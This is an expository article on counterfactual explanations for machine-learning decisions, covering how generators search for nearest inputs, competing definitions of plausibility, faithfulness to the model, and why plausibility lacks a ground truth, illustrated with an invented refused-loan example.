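# Measuring the plausibility of counterfactual explanations, and why there is no ground truth for it

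## Counterfactual explanations and how they are computed

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine-learning model would have had to differ for the model to make a different decision. The model takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's age and income, and returns a decision or a score. The explanation presents an altered version of the input, called the counterfactual, that gets a different decision, without describing the model's inner workings. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into machine learning with the example of an applicant who was refused a loan when she earned £30,000 a year but would have been given it if she had earned £45,000. By 2022 there were more than a hundred algorithms for producing counterfactuals, called generators, according to *Counterfactual Explanations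 for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022). Most generators try to produce plausible counterfactuals, meaning ones that are realistic in one of several senses. The 2017 method has no term for plausibility, and it may need one because of how it works.

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations for the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change before she applies again. A counterfactual that changes a single entry helps her check her file for mistakes, since a clerk can get one entry wrong and the rest right. To get the loan next year, she also needs to know how to bring about the change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates the profile that would have led to the loan from the actions that would have led the applicant to that profile. A counterfactual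 describes the profile. Identifying recourse, meaning actions that turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, also requires knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world outside the model.

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, but the law has since changed. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in the case, the customer must get an explanation that allows her to understand and challenge the assessment, and it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit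 scores*, take this as pointing to counterfactual explanations. They also warn that the available tools leave much freedom over which counterfactual to produce, so a firm that alone has access to its model can choose counterfactuals that show its decisions in the best light.

### A refused loan

In an invented example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who is 33 years old, earns 30,000 a year and has been in the job for 2 years. The same model would approve each of the four altered cases below.

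| | Age | Income | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant (refused) | 33 | 30,000 | 2 |
| A | 33 | 36,000 | 3 |
| B | 33 | 36,000 | 0 |
| C | 33 | 33,000 | 3 |
| D | 29 | 30,000 | 2 |

Each is a possible answer to the question what would have had to be different. Which of them should the bank send?

### The search for the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues choose the nearest counterfactual, an idea that comes from philosophy. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Freiesleben (2020) recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Lewis conceded that similarity between worlds was the weak spot of the theory. An algorithm that generates counterfactuals has to define this similarity numerically.

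Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the known answers in a set of examples. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Write x for the original input, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) for the model's output on that candidate and y′ for the output that the applicant wants. The generator looks for the x′ that minimises

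λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ step by step as it goes.

The squared term measures the gap between the candidate's output and the output wanted, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the candidate and the original. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance, and it has to be large for the candidate's output to get close to the target. Suppose the model gives our applicant an approval probability of 0.3, the bank lends at 0.5, and the probability climbs in a straight line to 0.5 as the input moves a distance of 1 in some direction. For any λ up to 12.5, the minimum along that line is at the original input. At λ = 125 it lies nine tenths of the way along, at a probability of 0.48, and at λ = 1,250 the probability reaches 0.498. So Wachter and colleagues solve the problem, raise λ and solve it again until the result is close enough. They trained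 a small neural network on medical records of women of Pima heritage and searched for changes that would have given each woman a diabetes risk score of 0.5. The counterfactuals they print score 0.51. Because the search can get stuck in a poor local solution, they start it from several random inputs and keep the best result; the others can serve as alternative explanations.

Most of the judgement goes into d. Wachter and colleagues propose, as a first choice to refine for each task,

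d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the absolute change in every feature k after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation. To get this deviation, one takes the median of the feature in the data, measures how far each person lies from it, and takes the median of those gaps. The division puts euros and years on a common scale, and it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot from person to person.

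Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes (the L1 or Manhattan distance) also tends to leave most features unchanged. Changing one feature by 1 gives a distance of 1, and so does changing two features by one half each. Since spreading the change out doesn't reduce the distance, the search can put all of it into the feature that moves the output most. With squared changes, the spread-out version gives a sum of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half that of the single change, so the typical result changes every feature a little.

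For the loan, suppose that the median absolute deviations are 6,000 for income, 2 years for time in the job and 8 years for age. The distance from the applicant is then 0.5 for D, 1.0 for C, 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B, so the formula selects D, in which she is four years younger. If the applicants in the data had been closer together in age, with a deviation of 2 years, the distance for D would have been 2.0 and the formula would have selected C.

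### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Evaluations of generators still report three properties that go back to this formulation. Validity is whether the model assigns the counterfactual the target class, meaning the decision it was meant to obtain. It is reported as a success rate for a batch of counterfactuals, or as the remaining gap to the target when the model predicts a number. Proximity is measured by the chosen distance between the counterfactual and the original, so a smaller figure is better. Sparsity is how few features changed. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the changed features, while Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 generators on 18 datasets, use the fraction changed. Under both definitions, a low sparsity score means a sparse explanation.

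All four loan cases are valid. D changes one feature and the others change two. Checking this takes the model, the applicant's record and the altered record. Running the model on the altered record shows whether the case is valid, and subtracting one record from the other shows which features changed and by how much. Other people's data are used only for scaling constants, if at all. These constants, such as the median absolute deviations, can be computed before generating any counterfactual.

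In *COUNTARFACTUALS*, Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) write validity, proximity and sparsity as functions of the model's output, the original and the counterfactual. Their plausibility term, which measures realism, needs a dataset as an argument, because the distance of 2.0 and the count of two changed features don't show whether people like B, with a good income and no time in the job, are common or almost unknown among the bank's applicants.

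### Why the nearest input may be unrealistic

Probability density measures how concentrated a population's cases are around a given point. It is the share of cases in a small region around the point, divided by the size of that region. Density is higher for combinations of age, income and job tenure that more applicants share.

The 2017 formula from Wachter and colleagues has no density term, and some of the counterfactuals they report are implausible. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance exam score, then computed what would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the race variable, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, took values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced it to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6 and another's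 had 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4. Using L1 distance with median absolute deviations removed these unrealistic averages. The student whose counterfactual average had been 8.4 now kept her real average of 2.7 and needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of her actual 18.3.

A better distance function and a cap on each feature's range will remove most nonsense of this kind, but they still treat each feature separately. An applicant aged 19 with 15 years in the job passes the range checks for both age and job tenure.

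Some unrealistic or unreachable counterfactuals are still useful. For the black students, the counterfactuals in this experiment changed race to white. Nobody can act on that, but it shows that the prediction depended on race, which may be the most valuable thing to know for someone contesting a decision. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, it reveals only some of the dependencies. Case D might similarly help an applicant who suspects that her age counted against her.

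The search for a nearest counterfactual stops on or just past the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one decision to the other, because going further would only add distance. When the examples of two classes separate cleanly, a well-trained model puts its boundary somewhere in the gap between them, where few real cases lie. Dandl and colleagues point out more generally that if all high-density regions are far from the boundary, insisting on proximity produces unrealistic counterfactuals. Delaney and colleagues add that a case just past the boundary is often a poor representative of the class it has entered. How much this matters depends on the data. Where approved and refused applicants overlap heavily, as they may well do in lending, many real applicants lie near the boundary, and the nearest counterfactual can be an ordinary person.

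The benchmark of Furman and colleagues also shows that proximity and realism can conflict, but don't always. The 2017 method and CADEX, a generator that grew out of research on fooling classifiers, produced close counterfactuals that may fall in low-density regions, and no generator was best on everything. PPCEF, which builds an estimate of density into its search, was second only to CADEX for closeness in the main comparison on classification tasks and still kept its counterfactuals in dense regions. On tasks where the model predicts a number, the 2017 method produced counterfactuals of clearly higher estimated density than its one competitor.

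In images, a counterfactual can be very close to the original without being plausible. A small grey-scale picture of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each of which is a feature. One standard attack on image classifiers shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down, whichever way moves the output towards the wrong class. No single shift is visible, but hundreds of them together can make the model classify a 6 as a 5 while a person sees no change. The altered image is an adversarial example, and Freiesleben shows that it can solve the same minimisation problem as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues had already called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and concluded that, for a counterfactual, coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close.

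*Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations* (2021) compares the closest counterfactuals for handwritten digits with those found under a plausibility constraint. In most of the examples, the closest counterfactual looks like an adversarial image, whereas the constrained search often yields a recognisable digit of the target class. The comparison covers only a few pictures, and the paper says that a true evaluation would need an extensive user study. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) demonstrates that the usual scores can favour the wrong image, since tiny adversarial-like changes can score better on minimality than realistic changes, which have to alter more pixels. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) still describes modern networks as highly susceptible to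 adversarial attacks, and notes that models hardened against these attacks give more meaningful counterfactuals but are often much less accurate.

Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations share the same mathematics, but Freiesleben distinguishes them partly by the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly so long as it is as close as possible to the original input. This distinction works for digits, where a person can see that the 6 is still a 6, but is harder to apply to a loan, where nobody knows for certain whether case B deserves approval.

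Researchers also disagree about why adversarial examples exist, which affects what a tiny pixel change can explain. Freiesleben reports one view that these images lie in low-probability regions the training data never covered. If so, the counterfactual shows how the model behaves where it learned little. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the model has picked up patterns that are truly predictive in the data but that people do not use. On that view, the invisible change accurately shows what the model relies on, and its only failing is that a person could not recognise it.

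The common remedy is to build realism into the search. Karimi and colleagues still minimise distance, but only over a subset of plausible inputs. Dandl and colleagues add plausibility as a fourth objective beside validity, proximity and sparsity, and return a set of counterfactuals, none of which is worse than another on all four objectives. Unlike the 2017 formula, both methods need a way to tell which altered cases are realistic.

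## What "plausible" can mean

Checking whether an altered case is realistic requires a definition of "realistic", and researchers define it in quite different ways. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) requires that the feature values lie within the ranges seen in the dataset and that no outlier test flags them. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, require that a counterfactual respect the constraints of reality, so that nobody's ethnicity changes and nobody's age goes down. Delaney and colleagues consider a counterfactual plausible if people would find it realistic, comprehensible and appropriate as an explanation. A counterfactual can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

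A counterfactual is *plausible as data* if the population the data came from could well contain such a case. This depends only on the altered case and the population, not on the original applicant, so a given profile is equally plausible for every applicant who receives it.

A counterfactual is *plausible as a change* if a person could move from the original state to the altered one. This depends on both states and their order, because some changes are irreversible. For example, a person can go from age 29 to 33 but not back. It also depends on the time allowed, since a person can gain eight more years in a job, but not within one year.

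A counterfactual is *plausible to people* if human judges find the altered case believable. Their judgments can differ, and can depend on whether they see the altered case alone or beside the original.

### The refused loan again

Case D is the applicant at 29 instead of 33, with the same income and the same two years in the job. Banks see many such people, so D is plausible as data, but it is impossible as a change. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example, in which the United States denies a Middle Eastern PhD student a visa to attend a conference. Students from other countries with much the same record may well get one, so the counterfactual describes a believable person, but the student can't change where they were born. Judges who see only D's record will find an unremarkable 29-year-old, but those who know that the applicant is 33 have to imagine her born four years later, and many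 would probably find that implausible. People's own counterfactual thoughts rarely alter natural or social laws, according to the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*.

Cases A and C look like the safe ones. Both give the applicant a third year in the job, with a pay rise of a tenth in C and a fifth in A, and both changes happen in ordinary careers. But the age column still reads 33, so the change is possible only if she completes her third year in the job before her next birthday. If a generator held age fixed and added five years in the job, the resulting record would look fine in the data, but she could never reach it.

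In case B, she earns 36,000 and has spent no time in the job. The change is easy to explain, since she could have moved to a better-paid job, but B is doubtful as a data point. If people tend to wait a while after starting a job before they ask for a loan, the bank will have few records like B, however often such moves happen.

In a more extreme version of B, the applicant gives up her job and sells the film rights to a novel for 400,000. Her record then reads 33, 400,000 and 0. Hardly any applicants have a record like this, so the case is improbable as data, but such sales do happen. A density estimate would give it a low score, and human judges may do the same. In *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, Goulding and Friedman had people rate 80 ordinary, unusual and impossible events. Ratings of whether an event was possible correlated strongly with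 ratings of how similar it was to events known to have happened.

Asemota and Hooker point to a more common form of the problem. If ethnicity is among the features, density may be higher around the ethnic majority, and an ordinary member of a minority can look improbable simply because the group is small. A generator that seeks dense regions may then give minorities worse explanations.

### Definitions built on the data

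Most formal definitions of plausibility concern whether a counterfactual is realistic as a data point. Karimi and colleagues sort these definitions into three groups, which require a counterfactual to have feature values within their admissible ranges, to lie in a likely region of the data distribution, or to be in the dataset or close to a typical example from it. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a realistic counterfactual should keep the correlations observed between features.

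The definition that recurs in recent work uses the target class alone. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, call a counterfactual x′ plausible if

x′ ~ p(x | y⁺)

where y⁺ is the target class and p(x | y⁺) is the true distribution of cases in that class. The symbol ~ means "is a draw from". *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) likewise measures realism under the distribution of favourable outcomes. Strictly, the formula describes a way of producing counterfactuals. A single one can't violate it unless it falls where the density is zero, so in practice researchers have to replace it with a score.

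Restricting the distribution to the target class also changes what a low value means. By Bayes' rule,

p(x′ | y⁺) = p(y⁺ | x′) · p(x′) / p(y⁺)

Lending data usually record who repaid, so y⁺ can stand for repayment. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 past borrowers, 500 repaid. Twenty borrowers resemble B, and four of them repaid. Another twenty resemble C, and eighteen of them repaid. Each profile makes up 2% of all borrowers, but B's share of those who repaid is 0.8% and C's is 3.6%. B's share is lower because people like B seldom repay, although they are as common as people like C. If the model approves B anyway, the approval may be the mistake, even though B describes a realistic person.

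Logical rules are another way to define realism. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, use rules that hold in a dataset and forbid certain combinations of values. A rule for the loan data might forbid anyone to have started their current job before the age of 14, which would exclude the 19-year-old with 15 years in the job. They use methods adapted from data cleaning to repair counterfactuals from existing generators. On four datasets, this achieved realism in their sense with relatively minor losses in proximity and diversity. A rule can exclude an impossible record without also excluding a rare one like the novelist, who breaks no obvious rule. A density threshold can't do this reliably. But a rule that holds in a small dataset only by chance may exclude kinds of people missing from the dataset.

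### Plausible and achievable

Asemota and Hooker distinguish plausible counterfactuals from achievable ones, calling plausibility objective and achievability subjective. For example, it is generally plausible for someone to gain a higher level of education, but a particular person may be unable to. Most people in the applicant's position could get a raise of 3,000 within a year or so, so C is plausible as a change. If her employer has frozen pay, C is not achievable for her.

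They use "plausible" in more than one sense. They introduce plausibility as the requirement that a counterfactual be "a possible state of being", which D satisfies, but then give decreasing age as an example of implausibility, which rules D out. Later they write that, for recourse, a counterfactual has to be something this specific person could be. This last requirement is the most demanding, and a lender rarely has the information to check it. Karimi and colleagues add that some features can change but can't be changed directly. A credit score, for example, changes only as a consequence of other things, such as regular debt payments.

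The two senses also explain an apparent disagreement about recourse. Asemota and Hooker hold that recourse requires plausibility, by which they mean that the changes are possible. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* uses the word to mean realism as data, and treats it as a desirable extra that isn't part of the definition of recourse. Both can be right, because an applicant who sells her novel has found recourse even if her record is odd. Karimi and colleagues caution, however, that a person who takes feasible steps into a region with little data may reach a state that the model can't classify with confidence.

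Recourse is harder to find when it must meet several requirements at once. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lets each simulated borrower decide which features are open to change, then searches for recourse with full knowledge of how the features affect one another. Without a plausibility constraint, the search found valid recommendations far more often, but they looked less like real data and would take borrowers more effort. In several settings, validity and plausibility both improved when borrowers were willing to change two features instead of one. A borrower who will change only one feature may have no realistic route to approval.

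### What people find believable

Authors often claim that people will find their counterfactuals plausible, and support the claim with a computed property. Delaney and colleagues identify three such properties: proximity to the original, representativeness of the data, and prototypicality, meaning resemblance to typical members of the target class. A counterfactual can have any one of these properties and still be a poor explanation. For example, a typical approved borrower might be 45, with an income of 60,000 and ten years in the job. Such a person is believable, but this counterfactual tells our applicant very little about why she was refused.

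Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, a survey of 100 methods, reject proximity as a definition of plausibility. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense. They write that nobody has said how close is close enough, and that papers use various distance measures without evidence that any matches people's sense of distance. They make a similar complaint about "good" features, such as those a person can change or those that cause the outcome. Most readers will agree that a counterfactual shouldn't alter an immutable feature, but it is unclear how many good features make it plausible. They also cite an experiment in which explanations that avoided sensitive features such as race and gender misled people into trusting a model more. Optimising for believability is therefore risky, because leaving out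 sensitive features can make an explanation more believable.

A counterfactual that is representative of the data isn't necessarily plausible either. Keane and colleagues show two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. One is a real recording from the dataset, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. The other, generated with the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, is only 3.88 away but contains a spike that an outlier test flags. They think neither would seem plausible to users. They also call it circular to declare a method plausible because its counterfactuals stay within the data distribution, and then to test the method by measuring whether they do.

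Keane and colleagues found no concrete evidence that plausible counterfactuals are more similar to the original, but they were writing about explanations of AI decisions. Psychology already had such evidence for proximity in counterfactual thoughts about one's own life. In *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) asked 44 people to recall events from their past and imagine how each might have gone better or worse. The participants later rated the alternatives on scales from 1 to 7. Plausibility correlated with perceived similarity at about 0.41, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for how easy the alternative was to imagine. The best statistical models still accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in plausibility.

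De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, confirmed the link between perceived similarity and plausibility in seven studies with 6,405 participants. People tended to judge a counterfactual less plausible when they attended to what differed between the imagined world and the real one, and attending to what was identical had the opposite effect. A counterfactual explanation normally lists what differs, so the same altered record might seem more believable if the bank also listed everything that stayed the same. Keane's objection to the distance formulas still stands, because these studies used people's ratings of similarity, not a score computed from a list of features.

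People judge plausibility by more than similarity. Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility*, use the example of John, who normally drives to work in 20 to 30 minutes and today took 40. If he had taken less than 40, how long would he have taken? They expect answers to fall between a typical value, such as 25, and a nearby one, such as 39. In an experiment to test why, the 207 participants included in the analysis learned about an alien animal whose blood sometimes contains an enzyme. Some learned that the enzyme makes the animal eat either very little or a great deal. When told that it had eaten one berry, they could infer that the enzyme was probably present, and they favoured both low and high numbers as alternatives, although high numbers are far from one. The pattern was weak or absent in people who had seen the same statistics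 but had learned that eating affects the enzyme. People thus seem to consider how common a value is, how close it is to the facts, and what could have caused it, so their judgements also involve the other two senses of plausibility.

In case B, a distance formula counts two fewer years in the job and 6,000 more in income as separate changes, but a person is likely to see one event, a new job, that explains both.

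In three experiments, Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026), in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*, found that judged plausibility doesn't depend on how hard an alternative feels to imagine, contrary to the explanation psychologists long favoured. They also found that the most plausible alternatives come to mind first. De Brigard (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Counterfactual Thinking*, reports that people who read about someone else's misfortune tend to alter that person's controllable actions, while those reflecting on their own emphasise outside circumstances. A panel of outside judges may therefore accept "if she had changed jobs" more readily than the applicant does.

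### Faithfulness to the model

A counterfactual can be realistic in every sense above and still explain the model poorly. In *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?*, Pezzali (2024) imagines a loan model that has learned that tall applicants usually get loans. A faithful counterfactual would make a refused applicant taller. Like the change of race in the law-school experiment, this change is useless as advice but informative about the model.

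Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness by changing one symbol in their definition of plausibility:

x′ ~ p_θ(x | y⁺)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and p_θ is the distribution of target-class cases that the model has learned, whether or not it matches the true one. Terminology varies between papers. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) calls a counterfactual "faithful" when it is not a local outlier and is connected to dense regions of the data, which is the same as plausibility as data.

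Altmeyer and colleagues derive a distribution over inputs from a classifier's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. They define the energy E(x | y⁺) as minus the logit of the target class and set p_θ(x | y⁺) proportional to exp(−E(x | y⁺)), so inputs with a high logit for "approved" count as typical approved applicants. They sample from this distribution by starting from random inputs and taking many small, noisy steps towards lower energy. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real training cases in the target class.

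Their generator, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search for a close and valid counterfactual. One is the energy, and the other applies when the model's prediction is uncertain, meaning that several labels remain credible at a chosen error rate. They compared ECCCo with the 2017 method and with REVISE, which searches a compressed representation of the data learned by a separate network. The table gives their averages for California Housing, a dataset of house values; lower is better. The ordinary model is a group of conventionally trained networks, and the joint energy model is a group also trained to generate data like the training data.

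| Model | Generator | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | 2017 method | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy | 2017 method | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary model, the most faithful counterfactuals were also the least plausible. With the generator unchanged, switching to the joint energy model cut ECCCo's implausibility from 1.94 to 0.69. Much of the implausibility therefore came from what the ordinary model had learned, which would not be clear from the 1.94 alone. REVISE scored almost the same for both models because its realism comes largely from the separate network, so its good score is weak evidence that the model itself has learned realistic patterns.

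Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible patterns. The evidence supports only a looser link. On handwritten digits, basic ECCCo scored worse for plausibility than the 2017 method with both networks tested. In a thesis supervised by two of the ECCCo researchers, Pezzali compared ordinary with joint energy training on eight pairings of dataset and network. Joint energy training made the counterfactuals clearly more plausible in two pairings and less plausible in two, and it made little difference in the other four. The thesis used default settings and left out the uncertainty penalty, so its results don't refute the link.

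The definition of faithfulness also relies on energies that ordinary training doesn't fully determine. Training rewards only correct probabilities, and adding the same quantity to every class's logit, even one that varies from input to input, changes the energies but not the probabilities. Two models that give every applicant the same probabilities could therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals.

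If the model is at fault, the remedy is to change it. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while the model is learning and compare them with real cases from the target class. Training then lowers the energy of the real cases and raises that of the counterfactuals, until the two are hard to tell apart. A further term makes the model more robust to small adversarial changes. They used ECCCo to generate counterfactuals for the resulting network and a conventionally trained one on nine datasets. Average implausibility fell significantly on seven, including reductions of about 6% on handwritten digits, about 10% on three real tabular datasets and almost 60% on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. There was no significant effect on the Adult census data or on artificial overlapping clusters. The reduction of "up to 90%" in the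 paper's summary comes from a second measure, which compares whole groups of counterfactuals with the target class.

Retraining improved plausibility but reduced validity. On the Adult data, the share of counterfactuals that reached the target class fell from 99% to 68%, and on credit-card defaults it fell from 100% to 72%. The plausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so the retrained model's averages on these datasets leave out more of the hard cases. This could explain part of the 10% gain on credit-card defaults.

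### Realism whatever the model has learned

Many researchers would still require every counterfactual to be realistic, however strange the model is. The simplest reason is that advice to grow taller doesn't help the person who receives it, even if it accurately describes the model's mistake. Asael and colleagues therefore repair unrealistic counterfactuals after generating them, without checking whether the model caused the oddity.

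*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) goes further and treats realism as part of describing the model correctly. It argues that an explanation should describe what the model does, which requires a change that is plausible in practice and that the model responds to strongly. We learn little about how an image classifier behaves in use from its reaction to pixel patterns that no camera will produce. The paper adds that realism alone is not enough, because a model can also have small, accidental quirks among realistic images, and a search may exploit one to flip the decision.

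Altmeyer and colleagues warn of the opposite error in their work on ECCCo: a generator that relies on its own representation of the data can produce sensible-looking explanations for a model that unrealistic inputs easily sway. This danger is real but limited. If A is valid, the model does approve A, so the bank tells the applicant nothing false by sending it. But A can't show that the same model would also have approved her for being taller. She doesn't need that information if she only wants the loan, but she does if she wants to contest the refusal, and so does an auditor.

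## Why there is no ground truth to check against

Anyone who can run the bank's model can check whether a counterfactual is valid. Checking whether it is plausible would require a similarly independent standard, a ground truth that Asemota and Hooker describe as still difficult to quantify. The reasons for this difficulty, and how much a bank can still find out, depend on which of the three senses of "plausible" is meant.

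### A distribution known only from samples

Whether a record is plausible as data has a definite answer once someone has named the population and decided how rare is too rare. The bank's future applicants have some true distribution of age, income and time in the job. But the bank has only the records of past applicants, and a sample is least reliable for the rarest profiles. If the bank has 10,000 records and 5% of the population share a profile, about 500 records will have it, with a typical error of 22, or about 4%. If only 2 people in 10,000 share the profile, the typical error is about 70%, and roughly one sample in seven will contain no one who has it.

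*Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026), a mathematical study of models that generate data by removing noise, proves a bound with the same pattern. Take n records with d features, and smooth both the true density p and its estimate by an amount t. With high probability, the error at a given point is then below

C · (ρ + √(pρ)), where ρ = log n / (n(2πt)^(d/2))

and C is a constant. Dividing by p gives the relative error, which is at most 0.11C where the density is 100 times ρ, but can reach 110C where it is a hundredth of ρ. These are ceilings, so the real error may be smaller, but in thin regions the bound promises almost nothing.

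The nearest counterfactual often lies in such a region. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) found a high risk on several datasets that counterfactuals are not continuously connected to real cases. Most of the leading generators at the time did not distinguish connected counterfactuals from unconnected ones.

Density is harder to estimate when there are more features. Dividing each feature into ten bands gives 1,000 combinations for three features and ten billion for ten, so even a very large lender will have no records for most combinations of ten features. *CINDES* (2025) shows that neural networks can learn a density faster if it has a simple structure, such as one built from pieces that involve only two features each. That helps when the data have such a structure, but the structure must also hold in sparse regions, where there are few records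 to test it. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) assumes access to a density estimator and sets a threshold that counterfactuals have to meet. A high threshold keeps them in the core of the target class, but the paper notes that it may put them out of the applicant's reach.

If a real applicant has the same record as B, then such people exist, unless a clerk made a mistake. Finding no such applicant in the records is much weaker evidence that they don't exist.

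Even if we knew the density perfectly, we would still have to choose which region counts as ordinary. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a population. The usual choice is the region of highest density, but which points are densest depends on the scale used. Suppose that incomes around 30,000 are twice as dense, per euro, as incomes around 90,000. If the bank records the logarithm of income for the same applicants, each density is multiplied by the income itself, and incomes around 90,000 become 1.5 times as dense as those around 30,000. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can even give every point the same density, and conclude that anyone who uses density to find anomalies should state the prior knowledge behind the choice of coordinates. A ratio of two densities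 avoids the problem because the conversion factor cancels, but it measures something different, such as how much more common a profile is among people who repaid.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Plausibility as a change is sometimes easy to judge. For example, we don't need data to know that nobody gets younger. It is harder to judge when changing one feature affects others. Our applicant stayed in her job, so nobody can observe what her record would look like today if she had left a year ago. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) explains that a randomised experiment doesn't help because it compares people who received a treatment with other people who did not, so nobody is observed in both groups.

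Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show how much this leaves undetermined. In their example, a person can change X from 0 to 1, and W is a score that depends on X and on a hidden trait U, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decision is favourable if W is at least 1. Here are two possible accounts of how X affects W.

| | First model | Second model |
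|---|---|---|
| W if X = 0 | U | U |
| W if X = 1 | 1 + U | 1 − U |
| Spread of W among people with X = 1 | normal, mean 1, s.d. 1 | normal, mean 1, s.d. 1 |
| Person with X = 0 and W = 0.5, if X had been 1 | 1.5 (approved) | 0.5 (refused) |

The person in the last row has U = 0.5 in both models, because W equals U when X is 0. Switching X to 1 adds 1 to the score in the first model and leaves it unchanged in the second.

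The two models agree on all the data anyone could collect on X, W and the decision, including data from experiments. U is symmetric, so values around 0.5 are as common as values around −0.5, and reversing the sign changes who gets which score but not how many people get each score. A trial that sets X to 1 for a random half of the population records only the scores, which have the same distribution under both models. If U were skewed, a trial could detect a simple change of sign, but not a model in which people's ranking under X = 1 is the reverse of their ranking under X = 0, so that the person with the best score gets the worst.

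The second model could describe a course taught in the morning (X = 0) or in the evening by a better teacher (X = 1). If U measures how much of a morning person a student is, a higher U helps in the morning class and hurts in the evening class.

The altered record with X = 1 and W = 1.5 is equally common in both models, so it is equally plausible as data and gets the same density score in both. But as long as the hidden trait stays the same, this person would have had that record after the change in the first model and could not have had it in the second.

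Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, used a similar pair of models to prove that, if the features a person acts on affect other features, recourse can't in general be guaranteed without knowing the true equations that link them, whatever the amount or type of data. In their example, the two models give answers of 0 and K for the same person, where K can be arbitrarily large. Knowing the true equations isn't always enough, because a person's record may be compatible with several values of the hidden traits. The result doesn't apply to a feature that influences no other feature, since changing it leaves the rest of the record unchanged.

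### Why a second attempt is not the missing observation

An obvious way to find out what an action does is to let the person take it and look again. Plečko and colleagues explain what is wrong with this through the example of an exam. A student's score is

T = X + 2 · ability − stress + sleep

where X is 1 for students who went to office hours and 0 for the others, and the three hidden traits are in standard deviations from the average. The pass mark is 1. One student skipped office hours, has an ability of 1, and arrived stressed (1) and short of sleep (−1). The score was 0, a fail.

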